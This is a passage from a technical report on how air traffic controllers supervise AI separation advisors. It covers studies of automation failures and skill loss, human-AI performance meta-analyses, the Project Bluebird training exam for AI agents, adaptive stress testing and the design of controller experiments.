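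Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, measured this delay with 204 university students. Each managed a simulated sector for three half-hour sessions, with about eight aircraft present at a time. For half of the students, the automation only highlighted aircraft at the same level on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would conflict. For the others, it resolved conflicts itself by making one of the aircraft climb. In both groups it handled 24 conflicts correctly and failed on the same six.

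Students with the automatic resolver took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts it missed than students without it. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each would close by more than 3 nautical miles in that time. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the missed conflicts they resolved, so the main harm was delay. This fits an earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which found that more automation improves routine work but reduces people's situation awareness and makes them worse at taking over when it fails.

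An advisor falls between the experiment's two conditions. It does more than highlight aircraft, but the controller still approves the manoeuvre and gives the clearance. The experiment therefore doesn't show how long the delay would be with an advisor. Professional controllers might notice failures sooner than students with less than an hour of practice. But the automation failed on one conflict in five, and people may react more slowly to a failure they see only once in several shifts.

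Griffiths and colleagues estimate that for each point a student's workload rose above their own average, on a scale from 1 to 10, the student became 1.75 times less likely to resolve a conflict the advisor had missed. For fatigue, the figure was 1.40. An advisor that stops giving advice in heavy traffic would therefore fail when the controller is least able to cope.

The effect of trust is much less clear. Students in this study were more likely to catch a failure when their trust in the automation was above their own average. In the group's previous study, higher trust made people slower to respond. The researchers suggest that trust may sometimes reflect a good sense of when the automation will fail, and would then help. They call for more research because so few of the earlier findings recurred.

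Trapsilawati and colleagues found no reduction in situation awareness when participants used their advisor. Participants still had to deal with each proposal, which may have kept them involved. If so, removing the effort of judging advice through one-click acceptance or automatic execution could make it harder for controllers to recover from a failure.

### Losing the skill

A controller may also lose the ability to solve conflicts without help. This would raise *u*, the unaided error rate in the model, and so increase the risk whenever the controller rejects a proposal or the advisor is silent. People who are better at spotting conflicts by hand tend to intervene faster when automation fails, so a loss of skill would also weaken the controller's check on the advisor.

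*Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* traces this concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's paper "Ironies of Automation", which described how machines designed to improve a human ability can weaken it. The marine navigation paper's main example is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The automatic flight system handed control to the crew after detecting faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and fell into the Atlantic. French investigators listed the absence of training in manual flying at high altitude among the contributing causes.

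The accident shows what can happen when a crew has to take over in a situation they have not practised. It does not show whether the pilots had lost the skill or never acquired it, and it involved pilots rather than controllers. A controlled study of skill loss in controllers would need two similar groups, one working with an advisor and one without. Months later, both groups would be tested without the advisor. The experiments described here last hours, so they can't detect a decline in skill over months.

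New controllers who train with the advisor may never develop the judgement that experienced controllers gained from years of solving conflicts by hand. If so, tests using today's controllers would make human supervision look safer than it will be once the next generation takes over.

### People and AI compared with either alone

The case for a supervised advisor often rests on the intuition that a person and a machine together must be better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this intuition in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* by pooling 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

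The effect sizes here are Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second figure was −0.27 for tasks that involved choosing from a fixed set of options, as a controller does in accepting or rejecting a proposal.

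People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 73% accurate, people were 55% accurate, and the two together were 69% accurate. In another experiment with the same design, on classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 81% accurate and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to follow the AI.

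This is discouraging for a learned advisor, because the controller may add less as the advisor improves. If the advisor became clearly better than controllers at choosing manoeuvres, their rejections might remove more good advice than bad. That alone would not justify removing the controller. According to the study, comparing the combination with people alone makes sense where law or safety rules out full automation, as they currently do in air traffic control. Average accuracy also gives no special weight to the rare mistake that a controller is there to stop.

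Two later papers qualify the finding. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to experiments from 2022 and 2023. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn when the AI was right. A typical participant attended one session with no practice, made about 30 decisions and never found out which were correct.

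Only 10 of the 74 papers in the original analysis included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each decision. In those conditions, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), compared with −0.17 in the rest. The estimates are uncertain, and the true difference could be close to zero. Berger and colleagues point out that no experiment varied this feedback directly, so something else about the 10 papers might explain their results.

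The original team repeated its analysis on newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the research, and by October 2026 it included 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). Few experiments tested the AI alone, so the second comparison rests on 171 of the 1,955 results. The team also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Even so, almost none of the research was in the 2024 analysis, so the matching result is good evidence that better AI has not removed the problem.

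These findings don't transfer easily to air traffic control. *AutoAnalysis* excludes systems that do not use generative AI, so it leaves out the separation advisors built so far. Many participants in both analyses were crowdworkers or students. People using an AI that is 73% accurate also see it make mistakes often. The studies don't show how a trained controller responds when an advisor that has been right 199 times is wrong on the 200th.

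### Checking each proposal independently

The most direct remedy is to stop unsafe advice before the controller sees it. A separate program can check each proposed manoeuvre against its own traffic prediction and discard any that would cause a loss of separation. If it caught 90% of the unsafe proposals in the earlier example, the share of advice that is unsafe would fall from 0.5% to 0.05%. Even if controllers accepted every remaining unsafe proposal, the rate of unsafe manoeuvres from the advice would be a quarter of the rate for controllers working unaided.

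That is a strong argument for the check, because its benefit does not depend on the controller's attention, but the two programs must make different mistakes. If half of the unsafe proposals come from a wind forecast that both programs use, the check can catch only the other half. If it caught 90% of those, *e* would still be 0.275%, and controllers who accepted 80% of the remaining unsafe proposals would be slightly worse off than without the advisor. The check therefore needs its own data sources where possible, and wide margins where it has to share them.

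A checker that examines only the advisor's proposals will also miss any conflict that the advisor has missed. A conflict probe that keeps scanning all the traffic can catch these conflicts. There is some laboratory evidence that people notice an automatic resolver's failure sooner if a separate display still highlights the conflicting aircraft. But a stricter check will discard more proposals and leave the controller without advice more often, especially in heavy traffic.

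### Showing confidence and reasons

An advisor could show its confidence in each proposal so that controllers can check the doubtful ones most closely. In the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference, and neither did showing an explanation. A confidence figure can help only if it is lower for proposals that are more likely to be wrong.

A learned policy does not output an estimate of how likely its advice is to be safe. If the 2023 policy gives a climb a probability of 0.6, it would select the climb 60% of the time, but this does not mean the climb has a 60% chance of being safe. Developers would have to estimate the chance of a loss of separation separately and check those estimates against what happened.

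A good estimate of which proposals are unsafe could be very useful. Suppose 0.5% of an advisor's proposals are unsafe, and it marks 5% of all its proposals as doubtful, including four-fifths of the unsafe ones. If controllers accept 60% of unsafe proposals when none are marked, 0.3% of all proposals become unsafe clearances. If they accept only 10% of the unsafe proposals that are marked, and still 60% of those that aren't, this falls to 0.1%. But 92% of the marked proposals would still be safe, and controllers who learned this might start to ignore the mark.

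Explanations may work better when people can find out whether the advice was right. Among experiments that provided explanations, Berger and colleagues found an effect size (*g*) of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, though the second figure comes from only 24 results and the true effect could be zero. *AutoAnalysis* links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, but not to outperforming the better of the person and the AI working alone.

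Controllers get poor feedback on advice in ordinary work. If they reject a proposal, they never see how it would have turned out, and if they accept one and the aircraft pass safely, they don't learn whether it left too little margin for error. After a shift, a simulator could replay the traffic as if the rejected manoeuvres had been carried out, to show controllers which rejections had been right. Nobody appears to have tested this with a separation advisor.

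Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) tested an advisor combined with a vertical situation display that showed participants how the aircraft's levels related to one another. Together, the two tools improved performance and situation awareness for both novices and professional controllers, even when the advisor was imperfect. A display like this helps the controller check a proposal against the traffic itself, which may be more useful than a sentence explaining why the system chose it.

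### Making the controller plan first

Another option is to hide the advice until the controller has decided. The controller's plan then can't be copied from the advice, and a disagreement between the two is a useful warning. Berger and colleagues consider it well established that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements is beneficial. In medicine, the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of some 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI were more accurate than either alone because people and AI made different kinds of errors.

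A computer can't average a left turn and a climb the way it can combine lists of diagnoses, so when a controller's plan differs from the advice, somebody still has to choose between them. The controller may simply keep the plan they thought of first. Planning first also removes most of the saving in effort. There may be time to do it with eight or nine minutes left, but with two minutes left the delay would force a larger turn.

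Delaying the advice until the controller has chosen a solution may be more practical if limited to a sample of conflicts in light traffic. The controller would stay in practice, and the service would learn how often the controller and the advisor disagree. This would not protect against a bad proposal in heavy traffic, when the controller would see the advice immediately.

### Dividing the work and practising without the aid

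Designers can give the person and the machine different parts of the task instead of having the person judge every answer. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, and their average gain was too uncertain to mean much. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with better results on both comparisons, though other differences between the experiments may explain this. De Rooij's doctoral thesis at Delft (2025) studies the division of flights between an air traffic controller and automation. But an automated system that handles its own flights is no longer an advisor and would need approval to act alone.

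The usual remedy for loss of skill is practice without the aid. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*, the airline association IATA recommends that pilots regularly fly by hand, because continuous use of automation could reduce their ability to recover the aircraft. This guidance is based on experience rather than experiments, and it does not cover how much practice controllers would need. Simulator sessions could include both traffic with no advisor and an advisor that fails without warning, because noticing a failure and solving conflicts by hand are different skills.

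Some researchers want the system to choose when to hand work back to the controller. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* describes a simulator that reduces automation when a controller's vigilance drops. At the high level of automation, the system resolves short-term conflicts itself. At the low level, the controller resolves them, and the display highlights any aircraft that has flown 1.5 nautical miles (about 11 seconds at 480 knots) since the controller last looked at it.

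Taking automation away could help a bored controller but would be dangerous for an overloaded one. The students in the experiment by Griffiths and colleagues caught fewer failures when their workload rose, and removing automation then would increase it further. A system would have to tell boredom from overload reliably, but the measures that predicted poor performance in one of the group's studies often failed to do so in the other. Scheduled practice in light traffic or in a simulator doesn't require that judgement.

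## Testing the advisor on its own

The rate of unsafe clearances depends on how often the advice is unsafe and how often the controller accepts unsafe advice. Researchers can estimate the first in a simulator without controllers, and they have good reasons to do so before controllers take part. A controller who catches a bad proposal keeps the traffic safe, so a test that records only the traffic can make a poor advisor look good. Controllers' time is also limited, and at the rates in the earlier example, 150 hours of it would produce about ten unsafe proposals, too few to show which situations cause them. Researchers also need realistic bad advice before they can test whether controllers notice it, and the advisor's own mistakes are the best source.

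### What a count of losses misses

Researchers usually score a separation system by counting how often aircraft come too close. Brittain and colleagues counted near mid-air collisions in 2023. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) also counts them. In that study, language models steer small drones, and a drone succeeds if it finishes the scenario without a near mid-air collision.

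A test record with no loss of separation proves little unless it covers many runs. If three independent runs contain no loss, the true share of runs with a loss could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. For a large number of runs without a loss, *n*, this upper limit is about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one half-hour run in 10,000 contains a loss, a developer would need about 30,000 runs without one, or 15,000 hours of traffic. A simulator running at 50 times real time could complete these runs in under two weeks.

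Running more simulations does not help if the aircraft stay apart only because nothing in the simulator goes wrong. Suppose two airliners are flying head-on at 480 knots each, 45 nautical miles apart. One is level at 35,000 feet, and the advisor proposes that the other descend from 38,000 feet to 34,000. At 2,000 feet a minute, the descent takes two minutes. The aircraft are then 13 nautical miles apart horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, so they pass safely.

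The margin is half a minute, because the aircraft will be within 5 miles of each other after two and a half minutes. If the second aircraft descends at 1,500 feet a minute, or its pilot starts more than 30 seconds late, the two aircraft will lose separation. A controller could remove the risk by stopping the descent at 36,000 feet until the aircraft have passed. But a simulator in which every aircraft descends promptly at 2,000 feet a minute would record the riskier clearance as a success every time.

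### A trainee controller's exam for machines

Instructors at NATS look for this weakness in their trainees' work. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has turned the first course for new controllers into a test for AI agents (programs that control simulated traffic). Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) call the test Machine Basic Training in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*.

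The course follows requirements from the British regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority. Instructors use practical exercises to assess 39 objectives, such as identifying separation problems and appreciating the relative speed of two aircraft. In 15 workshops, controllers and instructors decided which parts of the job an agent should attempt. They kept safety, controlling technique, planning and coordination, and left out communication and human factors.

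These choices make the test easier than the trainees' version in some ways. Agents send instructions through software and can address several aircraft at once, so a pass would not show that a controller could issue the same instructions over a busy radio. The exercises also fix each aircraft's exit level in advance, so agents don't have to negotiate with other sectors. Testers can switch off the wind for agents that cannot handle it.

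Agents can practise on about 30 exercises of increasing difficulty. The exam uses three others, each lasting 30 minutes, which the project keeps hidden as a test set. An instructor watches each run, grades each competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and writes a report justifying the grades. A certified assessor considers the three reports together and marks each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every competency to pass, but the exam has no fixed pass mark. Small, isolated errors are unlikely to fail a candidate, but a repeated flaw in technique may.

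Such grades are useful only if different instructors would give similar ones. To check this, Carvell and colleagues compared scores for 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors graded each run independently. The mean Spearman's rho was 0.59 and Kendall's *W* was 0.64. Spearman's rho compares how two instructors rank the runs, and is 1 if their rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Kendall's *W* measures agreement among all the instructors at once, from 0 to 1. With *k* instructors and no tied ranks, the two are linked by

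$$\bar{\rho} = \frac{kW - 1}{k - 1}$$

For seven instructors and a *W* of 0.64, this gives a mean rho of 0.58, so the two figures represent nearly the same finding.

Agreement was far lower when the researchers shuffled the scores at random, which rules out chance as the explanation. The agreement is better described as moderate than as strong, the word Carvell and colleagues use, because with a rho of 0.59 two instructors could easily disagree about which of two similar runs was better. Several instructors together can separate good controlling from bad, but one instructor's grade for one run is a weak basis for approval. The instructors were about as consistent in grading agents as in grading trainees, which is encouraging because unfamiliar machine behaviour could easily have divided them.

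The exam also requires Bluebird's simulator to reproduce the conflicts that the college designed. The researchers took 46 trainee runs of the three exam exercises, repeated the instructions in Bluebird's simulator and compared the aircraft's paths. The mean error in each exercise was between 0.17 and 0.26 nautical miles horizontally and between 10 and 37 feet vertically. Instructors had suggested limits of 2.5 nautical miles and 500 feet, half of each separation minimum. In the least accurate exercise, the errors for 7.9% of aircraft exceeded a limit, and the researchers checked by hand that these errors did not create or remove a conflict.

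### No loss of separation, but a fail on safety

The exam has been used to test two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers drew from training materials and interviews with experts. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a series of waypoints and levels, then repeatedly adjusts them to find a safe and efficient solution.

In the table, "pass" means that the assessor marked the competency satisfactory.

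| Agent and exam date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The developers learned from the written reports what to fix. In January, Hawk failed on coordination because three aircraft missed their exit levels, one by enough to involve two other sectors. The developers gave exit levels a higher priority, and in August every aircraft reached its level. They also made Hawk identify conflicts earlier and move aircraft into position sooner, which improved its planning grade. Falcon did well on coordination from the start because its developers had made the exit conditions a fixed requirement, but its highly optimised paths looked less like the techniques the college teaches.

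*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes Hawk as close to a passing grade. It is close by number of competencies, but the one it lacks is safety. Hawk also appears to have faced the same three exercises in both rounds, with detailed feedback in between, so some of its improvement may not carry over to new traffic.

The safety grades are the most important result for anyone building an advisor. Neither Falcon nor Hawk had a loss of separation in any exercise, so both would have had perfect scores by the usual count of losses. Yet Falcon's assessor found "multiple scenarios where safety was not ensured", and Hawk's noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. In the unsafe case, Hawk apparently issued the clearance before giving the headings that made the manoeuvre safe.

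An instruction maintains separation if the aircraft stay apart, and ensures it if they would also have stayed apart with a different wind, a slow pilot or no further instructions. In the example of the two head-on airliners, a descent to 34,000 feet maintains separation if everything goes as expected, whereas a descent to 36,000 feet ensures it.

This matters even more for an advisor than for an agent in sole control. The agent can correct a risky clearance with its next one, but an advisor's correction takes effect only if a controller accepts it, and controllers in the NASA trial rejected more than half of the proposals they received. Each proposal therefore has to be safe even if the controller accepts none of the later ones.

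### Learned systems have yet to take the exam

Neither Hawk nor Falcon learned its behaviour from experience. Pepper and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that Project Bluebird had developed five mature agents, some of them using reinforcement learning, but that the exam rounds had tested only the rules-based and optimisation-based ones. No learned agent appears to have taken the exam since.

The project's published learned agent is some way from being ready for the exam, which requires an agent to combine turns and level changes in a sector full of traffic. Carvell and colleagues trained the agent to steer two airliners around each other at 30,000 feet, and trained climbs and descents separately with a single aircraft. The agent's reward is based on a projection of what would happen if nobody intervened. This might teach it to ensure separation, but only instructors' grades could show whether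 it had.

Other developers can now try similar tests. Project Bluebird's *BluebirdATC* is an open-source version of the simulator with ready-made environments for reinforcement learning, and the project is running a competition for agents. Carvell and colleagues also plan to release an open set of exercises, because NATS cannot publish the ones its trainees take.

An advisor would also need a different form of the exam. Hawk and Falcon controlled every aircraft themselves, so they faced only situations created by their own earlier instructions. An advisor has to advise on traffic that a person has arranged, including the results of rejected advice. Testers could stop recorded trainee runs at chosen moments, have the advisor generate a proposal and have instructors grade it. Bluebird's software also lets a controller take over individual aircraft while an agent handles the rest.

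### Making the simulated traffic realistic

In the exam, aircraft behave as they do in the college's simulator, so instructors have to judge what would have happened if an aircraft had descended slowly. The simulator can also produce slow descents. Pepper and colleagues call it a digital twin, a detailed simulation that uses data from the real system. They used records of more than 20 million flights since 2016 to model the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre.

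An agent can take over one sector while the twin replays the recorded traffic around it. The agent receives a wind forecast but not the wind that moves the aircraft. A simulated pilot carries out instructions after a delay and can misunderstand them. For climbs and descents, the twin combines the physics of each aircraft type with random variation learned from past flights, so the same clearance produces a different path each time.

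Descents are the hardest part of a flight to model. For Boeing 737-800s in one week of July 2019, the twin's best single prediction of the descent rate was wrong by an average of 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard European performance model. Both errors exceed the margin of 400 feet a minute in the descent example, so an advisor should not rely on such a margin.

The random variation is realistic but not perfect. Pepper and colleagues compared how long real and simulated 737-800s took to finish descending, and found that the two distributions differed by an average of about 32 seconds. That would use up the half-minute margin in the example. They accept that such statistics are hard to interpret, and no regulator has yet set a limit for them. The twin also does not adjust to the performance of individual aircraft, and testers have to set up radio failures and other emergencies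 by hand.

Controllers can spot errors that these statistics miss. In an earlier trial, an agent handled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while controllers directed the traffic above. Karp and Iannotta report in the magazine *Aerospace America* that controllers' comments helped developers make the twin more realistic. For example, controllers could point out that a sector was the wrong shape or that an aircraft would not have entered it at that point.

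### Searching for likely failures

Random simulation finds common failures quickly but takes far longer to find rare ones. If a loss of separation requires three independent events, each with a probability of 1 in 100, random simulation will produce it about once in a million runs. Adaptive stress testing instead uses a second program, often trained by reinforcement learning, to search for the most likely way the system under test could fail.

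For a separation advisor, the search would work as follows.

1. Developers define the failure. It could be a loss of separation, or a proposal that would lead to one if the controller gave no further instructions.
2. They build a simulator of everything outside the advisor, including wind, descent rates, pilots' delays and controllers' responses, and assign a probability to each possible disturbance.
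3. At each step, the search program chooses the disturbances, the simulator moves the aircraft and the advisor responds.
4. At the end of the run, the search program receives a score that rewards a failure, with a higher score for more probable disturbances.
5. The program uses the scores to choose disturbances in later runs, then returns the most likely failures it has found.

If *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t* and *s*ₜ the state of the traffic, the search looks for the sequence that maximises

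$$\sum_{t} \log P(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{among runs that end in failure}$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities ranks sequences in the same order as multiplying the probabilities. In the descent example, suppose the chance of a descent too slow to be safe is 1 in 10 and the chance of a pilot starting too late is 1 in 50. The natural logarithms are −2.3 and −3.9, so the search should report the slow descent as the more likely failure.

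*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) applies this to collision avoidance. A run that ends without a near mid-air collision receives an infinite penalty, so a harmless flight never scores better than an unlikely failure. The simulator is too complicated for the search to control every detail, so the search instead chooses the seeds of the random number generators, the starting values that determine how the simulated sensors, aircraft and pilots vary. The search therefore requires no information about how the system under test works, which makes it suitable for testing a neural network.

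Researchers have used the method on real aviation software. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes tests of prototypes of ACAS X, the airborne collision-avoidance system, in encounters involving two or three aircraft. The researchers also ran a search comparing ACAS X with the older system it was to replace, and passed their findings to the developers while the design could still change.

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, tested the onboard computer that predicts an aircraft's path. They searched for inconsistencies in its predicted turns and tracks, hoping to find problems that tests written from the system's requirements would miss. Their search found more failures, and more probable ones, than the baseline methods did. This is good evidence that a directed search makes better use of simulation time,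 although the software they tested did not choose manoeuvres for other aircraft.

The advisor may still be unsafe even if the search finds no failures. As *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes, stress testing may not cover every scenario, so it cannot guarantee performance. The search can find only events that the simulator can produce, and it ranks them by probabilities that the developers supplied. The most likely failure may also be a small part of the total risk. If one failure has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 500 separate others each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the others account for 98% of the risk. Developers therefore need large random samples to estimate the failure rate, as well as a directed search to find the causes of failures.

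### Checking each proposal before display

Testing will miss some failures, so the advisor also needs to check each proposal during use. An independent check could greatly reduce the share of unsafe advice that reaches the controller, but the size of the reduction depends on which conditions the check covers.

| Check | What it covers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| One predicted path | The expected wind, descent rate and pilot response | Any departure from what it expects |
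| Many simulated paths | The variations that the program happens to sample | Rare combinations, and anything the simulator leaves out |
| Mathematical proof | Every variation within stated limits | Variations outside the limits, and errors in the model |

The descent to 34,000 feet would pass a check based on a single prediction at 2,000 feet a minute. Simulating many variations is much more likely to expose the problem. If a proposal would fail in 5% of realistic conditions, 20 random simulations would miss the problem 36% of the time, and 100 would miss it less than 1%.

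Agent Mallard, the rules-based agent that Kent and colleagues are developing, relies on this kind of check. It treats two aircraft as in conflict if they would lose separation after losing radio contact, which turns much of the instructors' idea of ensured separation into a test a computer can run. If Mallard can't find a safe plan after trying up to three successive changes, it sends both aircraft to free levels and alerts the controller.

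An advisor that proposes headings would have difficulty passing the loss-of-contact test. An airliner at 480 knots flies 120 nautical miles in 15 minutes, so an aircraft left on an open heading may leave the sector or meet other traffic. Mallard avoids this by keeping aircraft on fixed parallel lanes. A learned advisor could instead propose the turn and the return to the route together. Alternatively, the test could cover a shorter period, but instructors would have to agree how short.

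Simulation also takes time. Pepper and colleagues' twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real time, so looking 15 minutes ahead takes 18 seconds, more than half of the 30 seconds for which an AWARE advisory remains valid. Running simulations in parallel or using a simpler model would help, though the simpler model might miss more. Kent and colleagues also acknowledge that errors in the twin would carry over into Mallard's decisions. Testing Mallard in the same twin could hide those errors, because they would affect both the simulated check and the test.

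Formal methods use mathematical proof to cover every case within stated limits. For the descent, suppose the limits are a rate of at least 1,500 feet a minute and a pilot delay of at most 30 seconds. A slower descent or a later start always makes the conflict worse, so only the slowest and latest case needs checking. In that case the aircraft takes 3 minutes 10 seconds to reach 34,000 feet but has only 2 minutes 30 seconds, so the proposal fails the check. Turns, changing winds and several aircraft make the worst case much harder to find and the proof correspondingly harder.

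Wider limits make the guarantee stronger but rule out more manoeuvres. If the descending aircraft always descended at 2,000 feet a minute without delay, the check would approve the descent when the two aircraft were at least 37 miles apart. With the limits above, they would have to be at least 56 miles apart. If the limits allowed for a descent rate of 1,000 feet a minute and a one-minute delay, the distance would be 85 miles. An advisor with a check this strict might often have nothing to propose in heavy traffic.

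Developers could also try to prove that the learned policy itself never proposes an unsafe manoeuvre. Kent and colleagues consider such policies difficult to verify. The 2023 policy has layers of 256 units and uses the positions, speeds and intended routes of every aircraft nearby, so a proof would have to cover a very wide range of traffic. Verifying a small, separate checking program is more practical, and the proof remains valid when developers retrain the policy.

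Simulation and proof can establish only the properties developers have specified. Pepper and colleagues argue that automated tests, including formal methods, cannot capture the judgements trained controllers make about a situation. A proposal could keep all aircraft separated and still leave one too high to reach its exit level, as Hawk's instructions did in January 2025. The developers learned of this problem from an instructor's report, after which they could add a rule for exit levels. Instructors should therefore also grade a sample of the proposals that pass the automatic checks.

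## Designing experiments with controllers

Simulation can estimate how often an advisor gives unsafe advice, but measuring how often controllers would accept it requires experiments with controllers. Brittain and colleagues asked for human-in-the-loop experiments but didn't describe any. Earlier trials can't substitute for them, because NASA's had no matched runs without its resolver, and the MUFASA and MAHALO studies included no deliberately unsafe advice.

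### Three conditions on matched traffic

Experiments should test controllers with today's tools alone, with a conventional advisor added, and with a learned advisor added. The conventional advisor would choose manoeuvres by rules or search, as NASA's resolver did. Without it, researchers could not tell whether an improvement came from machine learning or from having any advice at all. Both advisors should use the same display and pass through the same safety check. NASA's controllers rejected more proposals when issuing them took extra work, so two additional clicks could lead controllers to reject good advice. Researchers should not tell controllers which advisor is learned.

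"Today's tools" has to mean the workstation that controllers use now. In the FAA trial, even the condition without advisories included planned features that controllers did not yet have. Hah and colleagues regretted that their schedule did not allow a true baseline. Their comparison shows what advisories add to a future workstation, but not whether that workstation with advisories improves on the present one.

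The traffic also has to be equally hard in every condition, and the simplest way to ensure this is to repeat it. But the FAA's controllers worked the same traffic nine times and may have learned its conflicts. Westin and colleagues rotated an artificial sector so that controllers would not recognise its conflicts. Rotation doesn't work in a controller's own airspace, where the routes are fixed. A quarter turn can also change which levels an aircraft should use, because eastbound and westbound flights use different ones.

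A better method is to prepare three sets of traffic with the same number of conflicts, at similar angles and with similar climbs and descents. Three conditions can be ordered in six ways and matched to the three traffic sets in six ways, which gives 36 combinations. If each of 36 controllers works through a different combination, neither practice nor an easier traffic set favours one condition.

Before the experiment, the researchers should run each traffic set with nobody controlling it, to identify every pair of aircraft that would lose separation unless a controller acted. Hah and colleagues made similar runs only after their experiment, to obtain baseline flight times.

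### Recording safety and the response to advice

The main measures describe what happened to the traffic and what the controller did with each proposal.

| Measure | How researchers take it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of separation and near misses | The simulator logs the closest distance between aircraft; a near miss could be any pair that passes less than a mile outside the minimum | Risky clearances that happened to work |
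| Acceptance of sound and unsafe advice | Researchers simulate each proposal with no later instructions, classify it, and compare it with the clearance given | Whether the controller checked the proposal |
| Time to detect a missed conflict | A clock runs from when the conflict becomes predictable until the controller reports it or acts | Conflicts the controller noticed but left for later |
| Takeover after the advisor fails | Researchers record the share of conflicts resolved without advice and the time taken | Failures that the researchers did not think to stage |

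Losses of separation are the most important outcome, but they are too rare to be the only measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an advisor halves the number of losses, researchers would need enough traffic to produce about 47 losses with today's tools. The NASA trial had one loss every 80 minutes in traffic well above normal. At that rate, each condition would need just over 60 hours, and in ordinary traffic it would need far longer. Instructors' grades and the closest distances between aircraft can supplement the loss counts because they provide information from every run.

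Controllers don't cause every loss of separation. In the FAA trial, the people playing the pilots caused two of the 12 losses and perhaps a third, and an unrealistic climb rate in the simulator caused another. People who don't know which condition a loss came from should therefore decide its cause.

A single acceptance rate does not distinguish between two opposite errors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* calls accepting incorrect advice misuse and rejecting correct advice disuse. Researchers have to report both, because a controller can eliminate misuse by rejecting all advice.

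Controllers also change proposals before using them. Westin and colleagues graded each response by how much of the proposal the controller kept. This scale is useful for studying preferences, but safety depends on the clearance the pilot receives. Suppose two airliners are four minutes from meeting head-on at 480 knots each, and the advisor proposes a 7-degree turn for one of them. They would pass 3.9 nautical miles apart, which is a loss of separation. If the controller adds 5 degrees, they pass 6.7 nautical miles apart. A researcher who counted the adjusted turn as acceptance would record misuse, even though the controller had caught the error.

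Response times need similar care. In MAHALO, response time was measured until the controller pressed a button, and the simulator then paused for ratings. Clearances went by datalink, so controllers made no radio calls. A test of an operational advisor should keep the traffic moving and measure response time until the pilot has read back the instruction.

For missed conflicts, Griffiths and colleagues measured both the share that participants resolved and the time they took. The average time alone can mislead. If four controllers resolve a conflict after 20, 30, 40 and 150 seconds, the average is 60 seconds. If the slowest never resolves it, the average for the other three is 30 seconds, so the failure makes performance look better. Researchers should treat an unresolved conflict as one that took longer than the time available, rather than leave it out.

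The traffic should also contain harmless pairs of aircraft that look dangerous. Griffiths and colleagues included 30 conflicts and 18 pairs that passed close together without losing separation. Without the harmless pairs, a participant could score well by treating every converging pair as a conflict.

Takeover is harder to stage realistically. Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, tested 20 professional controllers in Toulouse. The controllers worked for eight minutes with extensive automation, eight with ordinary tools, and eight with automation that malfunctioned. In the last phase, the system marked some conflicts as handled without resolving them. This failure is worth copying because controllers who see a conflict marked as handled have a reason to stop checking it.

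However, the malfunctions always came last, so their effects are mixed with those of time and tiredness. The controllers also met several inconsistencies within eight minutes, which is a much stronger warning than one failure after weeks of reliable service. A trial of an advisor should vary when the failure occurs and include failures with and without a message.

Borghini and colleagues also combined their measures into a performance index. They divided an expert's rating of the controller by the controller's own rating, then divided the result by the time the controller took to answer the rating prompt. If two controllers answer equally fast, one who gets a 2 from the expert and a 1 from themselves scores twice as high as one who gets a 5 from both. The index may reflect self-criticism as much as good controlling, so researchers should report safety measures separately.

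### Workload, awareness and gaze

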